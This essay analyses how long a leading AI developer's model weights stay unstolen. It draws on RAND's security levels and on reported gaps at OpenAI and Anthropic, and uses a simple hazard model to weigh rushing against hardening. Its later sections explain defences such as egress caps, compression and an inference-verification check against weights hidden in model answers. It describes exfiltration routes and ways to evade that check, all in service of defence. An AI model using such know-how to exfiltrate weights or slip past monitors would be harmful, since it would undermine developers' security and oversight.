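# How an AI leader's own choices lengthen or shorten the time before its model weights are stolen

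## Weights, thieves and the lead that theft would end

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained AI model's abilities. A developer produces them by running text and other data through large clusters of chips, and the weights of the most capable models fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services all have reason to want them. The developer or country with the best model (the leader) needs to know how long it will have the model to itself, and how much its own decisions about security and deployment affect that time.

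The weights are worth stealing because they are the product of nearly everything the leader spent. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose study of weight security supplied the scale most people in the field now use, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, many more employees know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

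Unlike paying customers, a thief also gets the model without its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, offers Claude Fable 5 for general use and keeps Claude Mythos 5 for invited organisations. The two have identical weights and differ in their classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document. The developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot delete a stolen file from another country's disks.

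### A deadline that moves

People usually state an AI lead as the number of months a rival would need to match the leader's model without its weights. This is the catch-up time, T. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the security supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that China's best models trailed America's by about six months. Theft can end the lead sooner. The theft lag is the time between a model's creation and a rival getting a usable copy of its weights. The leader has the capability to itself until theft or catch-up, whichever comes first, and the expected length of this time is the exclusive period, E.

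Suppose a leader with a six-month lead believes that spies will have its weights after three months. It must then use those three months for whatever it hoped to do with the lead, such as winning customers, speeding up its own research or repairing its country's software before attackers have an equally good tool. This gives it a motive to deploy the model widely and immediately, inside and outside the company, without first securing the systems that hold it.

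The reasoning is unsound because the three months depend on how many people can reach the weights, how many sites hold copies and how fast data can leave those sites, and the leader decides much of this. The theft hazard, h, describes the risk better than a date does. It is the chance per month that someone steals the weights, given that nobody has stolen them yet. Rushing can raise h, so a leader that rushes because it expects early theft may bring the theft forward. Hardening, the work of making weights harder to steal, lowers h but uses up part of the lead. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) points out that isolating systems and restricting staff access can slow model development.

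American developers justify their pace by the need to stay ahead of China. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that if a Chinese intelligence service can steal the resulting models, this pace gives them no lead, and they lose the spare months they might have spent on safety. Harjas concludes that America should not let its developers push the frontier until they can withstand state hackers. The reasoning about the lost lead seems sound to me, but the size of the effect is unproven. A state that could steal a model might do so in two weeks or in ten months, and with a catch-up time of six months, those two cases call for very different policies.

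Theft of the weights is only one way a leader can lose its lead. A rival can use distillation, training its own model on the leader's outputs, to copy some of the leader's abilities without a break-in. It can also learn the algorithmic insights, the research know-how behind the model, which fit in a conversation or a short document. Dean puts them at a kilobyte of text, compared with about two terabytes for the weights. Both methods shorten T rather than the theft lag. Even if the weights were perfectly protected, the leader's exclusive period would still end at T, which limits how much weight security can extend it.

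### RAND's five levels

The value of h depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from the leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack methods in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to military takeover. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. The figures below follow Dean's summary of those classes.

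| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Budget | Duration | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyists |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic, low-priority jobs | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Individuals or groups |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months | About 10 experienced professionals |
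| SL4 | Standard operations by foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Up to $10 million | About a year | About 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is only a tenfold increase in budget, but it matters most for the leader because states first appear as attackers at SL4. Dean's table puts SL4-class operations at more than a hundred a year worldwide, against all kinds of targets. SL5 operations are rare even for the strongest states. States are also less constrained than the budgets suggest. RAND warns that a state that has already built its hacking tools and infrastructure can reuse them, so one more attack costs it much less than the full price of the capability.

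The scale relies heavily on judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. Some of the widest disagreement was about exotic methods, such as reading secrets from a machine's stray emissions. RAND thinks its assessments are more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because nobody can score a method known only to its inventors.

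Dean added two numbers that RAND's levels lack, for how long a defence should hold and with what probability. In the *AI 2027* version, a developer is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal its best model's weights in under two months. This makes a level something close to a hazard rate, since a 5% chance of loss in two months is about 2.5% a month. If attackers of that class kept trying one at a time at the same odds, a developer that only just met the standard would have a 14% chance of losing its weights within a six-month lead and a 26% chance within a year. Several attackers at once would raise these chances. RAND makes the same point about its own scores, which describe the odds of a single operation.

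The definition gives no figure for attackers more capable than those the level is meant to stop. For a developer at exactly SL3, it sets a bound on losses to criminals but not to a foreign intelligence agency.

### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two unnamed people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected to the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access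 to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

Anthropic's objection deserves some weight, because outsiders cannot see every control a company runs. They can also miss weaknesses, so their assessment could err in either direction, and I would not put much trust in the difference between "at" and "just below". Whether the companies can stop states matters more for the theft lag, and there Anthropic agrees with its critics. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the weight security appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company's protections are meant for criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together novel zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about), are out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher bar.

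In the previous edition of the report, from February 2026, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. An employee with ordinary technical skills could meet this definition, because it depends only on access. RAND's third class of attacker includes disgruntled employees. If the August edition uses "sophisticated" in the same sense, Anthropic has excluded part of the class that SL3 is supposed to stop, which makes Rosen's "not even fully" plausible by the company's own account.

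In the spring of 2025, Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had been at the second level as of December 2024, mainly because of the insider problem, as around a thousand employees could interact with weights in their daily work. He thought Google might be at the third. Comparing his judgements with the December 2026 ratings suggests a gain of up to one level in two years, though different people made the two assessments and the later one may not use the two-month test.

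Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder, for three reasons that ai.rud.is lists. New computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies, creating more places to attack. AI models improve faster than defences mature, which helps attackers. As developers close the legitimate and semi-legitimate ways of getting at a model's abilities, with tighter customer checks and measures against distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. If this is right, h rises over time for a developer that merely keeps its present defences, and blocking one way of eroding the lead shifts some effort to another. Outsiders have limited ways to check how well the present defences work, because Anthropic names ten controls in the appendix but blacked out its caveats on six.

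### The public record of theft

The public record of thefts is short, even with defences at this level. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reported the two leaks in March 2023, when a language model from Meta appeared online, and in January 2024, when the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. No one has shown that a state was behind either leak. The December 2026 coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic describes exposure but mentions no completed theft.

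Some break-ins at AI companies have stopped short of the weights. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, according to Harjas. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October, hackers working as testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack, its workplace chat system, through flaws in other companies' products. An intruder is more likely to find algorithmic insights in a chat system than terabytes of weights.

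A leader can take little comfort from the absence of a known state theft, because an intelligence agency that stole a frontier model would neither post it nor boast about it. A hobbyist probably would do one or the other, so silence is decent evidence that no hobbyist has succeeded. RAND reports that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

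Suppose a hypothetical analyst thought there was a 30% chance that some state had already stolen a particular model, and that four out of five such thefts would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should lower the estimate only to about 26%. Silence is therefore weak evidence about whether a state has stolen the model, and it does not show that a theft has happened.

Victims may not know of a theft either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The path had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it led to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. The contractors could use the models but never reached the weights, so this was not weight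 theft. The delay was in detecting the access, which Anthropic cut off within 90 minutes of finding out.

*AI 2027* is more optimistic about how soon a theft would be detected. In Dean's forecast, China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month. If RAND's experience of state intrusions is the better guide, a leader could spend much longer planning as if it alone had the model, and holding back deployments to protect weights its rival was already running.

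## A simple model of when rushing defeats itself

A leader that rushes expects to gain more from each month of exclusive access to its model, but it may get fewer such months. Whether this is a good trade depends on numbers nobody has, because the public record of thefts is too short to estimate how likely a theft is in any given month. The simple model below is an illustration with invented inputs. It can show which inputs matter and roughly when rushing stops helping the leader, but it cannot predict how long OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights will stay safe.

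### From hazard to exclusive period

Suppose the hazard stays at h from the day the leader's model exists. The probability that the weights are still safe after t months is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. When h is small, it is close to the chance of theft in the first month, so an h of 0.05 means a 4.9% chance. The gap widens as h grows, because h is a continuous rate. An h of 0.5 means a 39% chance of theft in the first month, and an h of 1.0 means 63%.

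Adding up this probability over every moment until the rival catches up, from 0 to T, gives the exclusive period:

E = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

E is close to T when theft before catch-up is unlikely. As theft becomes almost certain to come first, E approaches 1/h, the average wait for a theft, and T barely matters. An extra month of T adds only e^(−hT) months to E, because the leader benefits from it only if the weights are still safe when it comes. With T at 8 months, the gain is about 20 days when h is 0.05 and about half a day when h is 0.5.

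Eight months is a plausible catch-up time for China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months apart from each other. T can be longer than the lead people usually quote. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of AI pauses, assumes that a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because the rival learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

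Let b be the leader's gain from each month of exclusive use, measured in revenue, research progress or repaired software. The leader's total gain is b × E.

### How much rushing has to earn

Rushing raises b, but it also raises h and, through distillation, can shorten T. Any rise in h or fall in T shortens the lead, but the leader may still benefit from rushing if it gains enough from each remaining month. Rushing defeats itself when E falls by a larger factor than b rises, because the leader then gains less in total than if it had been patient.

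If a leader has fairly good security, with an h of 0.05, and a T of 8 months, it has a 33% chance of losing the weights before the rival catches up, and its E is 6.6 months. If rushing doubles h to 0.10, E falls to 5.5 months, so rushing benefits the leader if b rises by more than about 20%. A company could probably raise b that much by expanding access to its best model from a few invited partners to the whole market.

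Now suppose the leader's security is poor and h is 0.5, so that theft would come after two months on average. E is then 1.96 months. Doubling h to 1.0 cuts E to 1.00, so b must nearly double before the leader gains anything.

In both cases, doubling the hazard h multiplies E by (1 + e^(−hT))/2, which is always between a half and one. The leader therefore loses less than half of its exclusive period, so if doubling b also doubles h, the leader still gains overall as long as T does not change. When h is high, the gain is very small.

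This weakens the argument that a leader should rush because theft is coming soon. If rushing multiplies h, the sooner a leader expects theft, the larger the rise in b needed to justify rushing. The argument would hold if rushing left h unchanged, because any rise in b would then be pure gain.

Distillation increases the rise in b needed to justify rushing for a leader with good security. If rushing doubles its h from 0.05 to 0.10 and also cuts T from 8 months to 6, E is 4.5 months and b must rise by 46%. The two lost months of catch-up time reduce E slightly more than the doubled hazard does. The same cut in T barely affects a leader whose h goes from 0.5 to 1.0. Its weights will probably be stolen well before rivals could catch up through distillation, so its E is 1.00 month whether T is 8 or 6.

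The two-month cut is a guess, though the direction is well supported. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, credits distillation with "significantly shorter AI development timelines" but gives no figure in months. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the rival lengthens a 12-month catch-up by 2.9 months. Rushing inside the company can also shorten T, because more staff then learn how the model works. A separate RAND study warns that the theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could compress years of progress.

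### How much hardening has to save

Suppose the leader can halve h by spending six weeks on security before it trains the model. The delay adds no risk of theft, because the model does not exist yet. But the rival keeps working, so T falls from 8 months to 6.5.

The six-week delay has a recent precedent. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least that long, from November 2026 to January, as Amodei announced in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes. It did so mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. No one knows how much this will lower Anthropic's theft hazard, and the halving is an assumption.

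Hardening lowers the poorly secured leader's h from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises its E from 1.96 months to 3.2. The delay takes six weeks off the end of its lead, but that barely reduces E, because the leader would probably have lost the weights long before then. Hardening would still raise E if it lowered h only from 0.5 to 0.48.

The same decision hurts the leader with good security. Its h falls from 0.05 to 0.025, but its E also falls, from 6.6 months to 6.0. Even perfect security would not make up for the delay, because with no risk of theft the leader would still have only the 6.5 months until catch-up.

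Hardening therefore gains the leader time when theft would come well before catch-up, and can lose it time when theft would not. With these inputs, the break-even h is just under 0.10, where the chance of theft before catch-up is 54%. To halve h, the leader at 0.5 could give up as much as 5.3 of its eight months and still break even, while the leader at 0.05 could give up only about three and a half weeks.

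It is hard to say where a real developer falls on this scale, but Dean's two-month definition of a security level gives one reference point. Setting e^(−2h) equal to 0.95 gives an h of 0.0256, or about 2.6% a month. A leader with that hazard and a T of 8 months has an E of 7.2 months, and it should not spend six weeks on hardening, however good the result. But 2.6% is the hazard from only one attacker, at a developer that only just meets the standard. Two such attackers working independently bring h to about 0.05, and four bring it to about 0.10, where six weeks of hardening starts to be worthwhile.

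At SL3 this still leaves out foreign intelligence agencies. RAND's definitions do not provide the missing estimate, because they require only that an SL3 system can "likely thwart" criminals and insiders, and they specify no period or percentage. The hazard from states could be close to zero in a month when no state is trying to steal the weights, or very high when one is.

A leader can decide whether to harden without knowing its h. Suppose it thinks h is either 0.05 or 0.5. It should average the outcomes under the two hazards rather than the hazards themselves, because E does not fall in a straight line as h rises. Six weeks of hardening gains the leader 1.25 months of exclusive use if h is 0.5 and loses it 0.6 months if h is 0.05, so hardening is the better choice if the leader thinks the chance that h is 0.5 is above about a third. Anthropic itself says its protections are not meant to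 stop sophisticated state attackers, so a third does not look like a high threshold for a developer that a state has decided to target.

### Loosening the assumptions

A constant hazard suits an attacker who searches for a way in at a steady pace. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which treats security as a game in which the defender moves first, uses a constant hazard for the time an attacker needs to find a flaw. But weights are so large that a cap on outgoing data (an egress limit) can keep them from being stolen in the first weeks, even with an intruder inside.

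Suppose such a limit keeps the weights safe for two months, after which h is 0.5 until catch-up at month 8. E is then 3.9 months, about twice what it would be if the same hazard applied from the first day. If rushing doubles the later hazard but leaves the safe period alone, E falls to 3.0 months and b has to rise by only 30%. If rushing also removes the limit, for instance because the company needs fast links to many new sites, E falls to 1.0 month and b has to be almost four times as high. A leader considering a wider deployment should find out whether it would remove such a limit before considering the later hazard.

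Attackers can also respond to what the defender does. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models competing investments in AI for cyberattack and defence. In its model, a defender that invests more also raises the attacker's return on investing, because there is more defence to erode. Work that should have halved h might then reduce it by less. This matters for a leader near 0.10, where hardening is barely worthwhile even when everything goes to plan. It would hardly affect the leader at 0.5, which needed only a tiny reduction to break even.

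The hazard h also combines several routes to the weights. If the routes are independent, their hazards add. Network intrusion might contribute 0.30, insiders 0.15 and a copy at a partner's site 0.05, for a total of 0.50. Halving the total would require, for example, halving all three or cutting network intrusion to 0.05. Securing the partner's site completely would still leave h at 0.45. RAND likewise notes that distinct kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, and that spending heavily on defending against one does not compensate for a gap in another. If a less secure extra copy exists, a thief can take it and avoid the other defences.

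In practice, the routes are only partly independent. A thief who finds one closed can put more effort into another, so closing a route reduces the total hazard by less than that route's term in the sum. Some defences also work on several routes at once. RAND notes that measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as staff or take over their devices. Limiting access could therefore lower both the insider and the network terms.

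The assumption that theft ends the lead completely affects the answer much more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no leader can get very far ahead while well-resourced rivals can steal its weights, provided the thief is skilled enough to use and improve the model. A thief with too few chips might run the stolen model for its own researchers but be unable to serve the leader's customers.

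To allow for this, suppose the leader keeps a share r of its monthly gain between the theft and catch-up. Its total becomes b × (E + r(T − E)). If r is a half, the leader with an h of 0.5 needs b to rise by only 11% to justify doubling its hazard, instead of nearly 100% as before. Six weeks of hardening, which previously looked well worthwhile, now lowers its total by 2.5%. In this example, hardening raises the total only if the leader would keep less than about 45% of its monthly gain after a theft, so the rival's ability to use the weights matters as much as its ability to steal them.

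The product b × E can also understate the case for hardening. A rival with plenty of chips might combine the stolen model with its own research and pull ahead, and the leader would then lose more than its remaining months of exclusive use.

### When the benefit compounds

The calculation so far assumes that each month of exclusive use is worth the same. This is probably wrong for a developer that uses its model for AI research. A better model speeds up work on its successor, so the leader may be able to do much more in the eighth month than in the first.

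Let the monthly benefit start at b and grow at a rate g. The leader's expected total is then

b × (1 − e^(−(h−g)T)) / (h − g)

which is the earlier formula with h − g in place of h. If g is larger than h, the benefit grows faster than the risk of theft erodes it, and the last months before catch-up carry the most expected value. If h is larger, the first months still carry the most.

A g of 0.2 a month, which doubles the benefit every three and a half months, is in line with one published scenario. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes AI progressing from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with half of the progress in the last three. Better models make research ten times as fast, and growth in computing power multiplies that by almost three, for an average growth rate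 of 0.19 a month. Gan assumes these figures for the scenario, and most of the growth comes at the end, but they make 0.2 a reasonable value to try.

| Leader's choice | Result if the benefit is flat | Result if it grows at 0.2 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Rush: h from 0.05 to 0.10 | b must rise 20% | b must rise 26% |
| Rush: h from 0.05 to 0.10, T from 8 to 6 | b must rise 46% | b must rise 88% |
| Rush: h from 0.5 to 1.0 | b must rise 96% | b must rise 143% |
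| Harden: h from 0.05 to 0.025, T from 8 to 6.5 | Total falls 9% | Total falls 22% |
| Harden: h from 0.5 to 0.25, T from 8 to 6.5 | Total rises 64% | Total rises 83% |

Compounding makes rushing harder to justify in every case, because it makes the months that rushing puts at risk more valuable. The case with distillation changes most, where the leader loses the two most productive months of its lead. When the hazard is high, doubling b no longer makes up for doubling h.

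With compounding, the leader that expects early theft gains more from hardening than before, while the other leader loses more because six weeks at the end of its lead are now worth more. The hazard at which hardening becomes worthwhile rises from just under 0.10 to about 0.14. Dean wrote that a lead in AI research speed "has the ability to compound" and that this should give developers enough reason to reach SL3. That follows if they face early theft, but otherwise compounding is a reason to get on with the research.

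Rushing can also speed up growth if the leader immediately uses the new model for its own research. Suppose this raises g from 0.2 to 0.3, doubles h from 0.05 to 0.10 and leaves b and T unchanged. The leader's total rises by 28%. If the leader also releases the model widely, and distillation cuts T to 6 months, its total falls by 25% unless the release brings in enough to make up the difference. If h instead rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the leader's total falls by more than half even if T stays at 8 months, because the leader loses the weights before the faster growth adds much.

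Deploying a model inside the company and releasing it to the public are therefore separate decisions. A leader with good security might use its model for research immediately and delay the public release, while one with poor security would do better to improve it before doing either. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a company that gives thousands of staff and AI agents access to a model may raise h by far more than a factor of two.

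There is some evidence that when research compounds, a pause delays progress by more than its own length. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting group's model of AI progress to study a rule under which a developer waits before using each new frontier model for research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The wait applies to every new model, so a single pause would cause less delay than these figures suggest. Gan finds a milder effect from halving the share of computing power that goes to research, which stretches the 18 months to only 22.1 because the slower developer reaches the later stages with more chips.

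The benefit's real growth rate is uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This shows that having the best model already helps with research, but it measures that help at only one moment, and g depends on how quickly the help is increasing.

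Forecasts of the increase differ widely. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the same forecasters' model, mainly changing how quickly AI learns to judge whether a promising test result will be valuable in real use. AI that outperforms top human experts arrives in February 2029 if this learning is slow and in June 2027 if it is fast. A difference this large can change whether a leader should delay for hardening. A leader with a hazard of 0.12 should spend the six weeks on hardening if its monthly benefit is flat, but should skip them if the benefit doubles every three and a half months.

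## How hardening delays theft

Hardening can lengthen the theft lag by keeping thieves away from the weights, which lowers h. It can also slow the flow of data out of the leader's clusters, so that a thief who gets in needs weeks or months to copy the file. How much slowing the flow helps depends heavily on how many customers the leader serves.

### Keeping thieves away from the weights

An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop can often work through the company's network to more valuable machines. Isolated clusters block this route. At SL3, RAND calls for storing the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else. At SL4, those machines are physically separate from other systems, and every connection to the outside passes through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. At SL5, the machines have no network connection, except those holding copies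 that serve customers. Protecting those copies to the same standard would take specialised hardware that RAND said still needed research and development.

Some developers had not completed even the first of these steps by May 2025. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, reported that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American developers the option of SL5.

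Isolation does little against people authorized to enter or a thief who carries out the disks. It is also imperfect against states. One example RAND cites is a survey of fifteen years of state efforts to get malware from connected machines to isolated ones.

Requiring two people to approve each sensitive action guards against a lone insider or a thief who has stolen one account. At RAND's SL3, making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and changing the code that controls access requires approval from two. At SL4, changes to the code around the weights must also wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so that a hacker who controls several employees' machines cannot propose, approve and apply a change overnight.

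The rule fails if two approvers work together, and that risk grows quickly with the number of people who can approve. Two-person approval therefore gives little protection at a company where most researchers qualify as the second person. If 1% of staff secretly worked for a rival, independently of one another, 1,000 eligible approvers would include about ten of them, and their handlers could arrange for them to approve each other's requests. With 20 approvers, which is RAND's SL3 limit on how many people may copy the weights, the chance that at least two work for the rival is about 1.7%.

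Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. That part runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and it releases the model's answers but never the weights or the decryption key. An intruder with full control of the server, or a dishonest employee of a cloud company, would find only encrypted data.

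RAND's experts disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 require, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. In mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use on AI chips, and the versions available then did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Confidential computing also fails if the signed code has a flaw that lets the weights out.

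Monitoring of outgoing data looks for unusual volumes, long connections and answers that do not read like text. At SL4, RAND wants every communication with the weights to match a short list of understood uses, with an alarm for anything else, and the logs kept on hardware where nobody can edit them. Monitoring prevents theft only if the security team notices the alarm and cuts the connection before the file is gone, so it helps far more when the weights take weeks to copy out than when they take an hour.

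No single measure covers every route, and RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a one-in-three chance of failing against some attacker, the chance of all of them failing would be 11% with two layers, 1.2% with four and 0.015% with eight. Real layers often share administrators or suppliers and can fail together, so the true chance would be higher.

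### How fast the weights can leave

An egress limit slows theft no matter how the thief got in, as long as the weights have to leave over the network. If the machines that hold a 10-terabyte model can send out only about 2 megabytes a second in total, copying it out takes 60 days. In the earlier example, two months of safety roughly doubled E for the poorly secured leader.

The leader has to fit its legitimate traffic under the same cap. The traffic figures in the table are invented and assume plain text at 4 bytes a token. Thieves can compress weights, so a limit based on the full file size is weaker than it looks. RAND advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, as the last column does.

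| Service | Text sent out per day | Time to move 10 TB | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only: 5,000 staff, 100,000 tokens each a day | 2 GB | 5,000 days | 500 days |
| Product: a billion users, 1,000 tokens each a day | 4 TB | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| One of 100 equal sites serving the same product | 40 GB | 250 days | 25 days |

For the research-only service, even an attacker who controlled every outgoing byte would need 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to steal the weights. With RAND's allowance, it would still take 500 days, about twice as long as an eight-month catch-up time. A leader in this position can almost stop worrying about theft over the network and focus on theft through people and disks.

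For the product with a billion users, a cap set by total traffic would barely slow a thief. It has to allow 4 terabytes a day, enough to steal the whole model in two and a half days. A cap of 2 megabytes a second can serve a little over 40 million such users, or about 4 million if the leader wants the same two months with RAND's allowance. To serve more, the leader has to accept a shorter safe period or limit the traffic another way. With images and video, the cap would serve far fewer users.

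If 100 sites share the product's traffic equally and each has its own limit, a thief who controls one site needs 250 days to take the full file. A thief who controls ten, and takes a different tenth of the file from each, is back to 25 days, or 2.5 days with the allowance. Separate limits help most when one break-in cannot give access to several sites, for instance because different administrators run them. They do not reduce the number of sites a thief can try to break into.

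RAND's own caps are too tight for any mass-market product to meet. One of its SL3 options lets researchers run any code they like on the weights, provided the total output stays under about 1% of the weights' size a year. Its example is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4 the cap covers every connection, at about 5% a year, and hardware such as low-bandwidth cable enforces it. For a 10-terabyte model, the SL4 cap is 1.4 gigabytes a day. The research-only service would slightly exceed that, and the product with a billion users would output almost 3,000 times the cap. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network, and Thiergart lists whether developers could keep serving models at all under SL5 as an open question.

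The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought the limits were very effective and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging by the arithmetic, the first group may be right about a research cluster and the second about a consumer product.

Even a very tight cap does not protect algorithmic insights. Dean's kilobyte of text would pass through RAND's 400-kilobyte-an-hour limit in nine seconds.

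### Compressing the legitimate traffic

A leader could serve the same customers under a lower cap if the answers sent to them took up less space. AI-generated text is very compressible when both ends of the connection have the same language model. The model predicts each next token, and the compressor uses very few bits for tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. An ordinary open model shrank the text to 18% of its original size. With small add-ons, each trained on one subject such as code or creative writing, the model shrank it to 9% when given the right add-on and 10% when software had to choose the add-on from the user's prompt alone.

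These percentages are relative to text stored as token numbers, which take about 2 bytes each, half the figure in the table. Compression to 10% would therefore cut the research-only service's output from 2 gigabytes a day to about 100 megabytes. Over a year, that adds up to 3.6% of 1 terabyte, so the service would fit under RAND's SL4 cap even with the tenfold allowance. The mass-market product would still send out about 200 gigabytes a day, enough to carry out the full model in 50 days, or in five with the allowance. Compression would slow the theft of its weights a great deal, but it would not keep them safe for long.

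The method is also fragile, because the computers at both ends must make exactly the same predictions, and small rounding differences between them can make the rest of a message unreadable. When it works, though, no information is lost. The cap also applies to the thief, who has to send the weights through the same narrow connection.

Shortening a model's answers before compressing them reduces their size further. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites to between 3.4% and 3.9% of the original size. They did not test whether the short versions were as clear or complete for a human reader.

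In their most extreme scheme, the large model inside the protected cluster sends out only yes-or-no answers. A small model outside the cluster drafts a response to the customer and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model replies with one bit to each, and the small model revises its draft. A weaker and less protected model would therefore write everything the customer reads. If a billion users each asked for two responses a day, 2.5 gigabytes a day would leave the protected cluster, not much more than in the research-only case.

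The small model's answers still fall short of the large model's. Rinberg and colleagues tested problems that the small model, Claude Haiku, got wrong and Opus got right. After asking ten questions, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of them on five easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on three harder ones. Haiku achieved much of this improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19% of the problems in a school mathematics set, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On a set of competition problems, it did better alone, solving 11% compared with 7%. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which a real service could not. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Customers who paid for the large model would mostly be getting the small one, so for now ordinary compression looks like the more useful result.

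### Checking answers for hidden data

A cap on outgoing data does not distinguish a customer's answer from a piece of the weights. A thief who controls the server running the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and send them to an outside account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a check designed to detect this kind of hiding.

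The system logs every prompt and answer together with the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. A separate server takes a random sample of the logged answers, runs them through a trusted copy of the model and flags any token that copy would have been unlikely to produce with that seed. In tests, about 98% of tokens had only one plausible value once the seed was fixed, and the rest had more than one because of tiny rounding differences between runs. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can hide data only in the choice among those values.

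Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the check could limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, while wrongly flagging under 1% of legitimate tokens. A thief would then need more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

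Rinberg and colleagues calculated the factor of 200 without observing any attempted thefts. They counted how many tokens the checker would accept at each point and worked out the most that a thief could encode by choosing among them. Real thieves would probably manage less. But the calculation used ordinary prompts, and it is an open question whether a thief could find prompts that leave many more tokens undecided.

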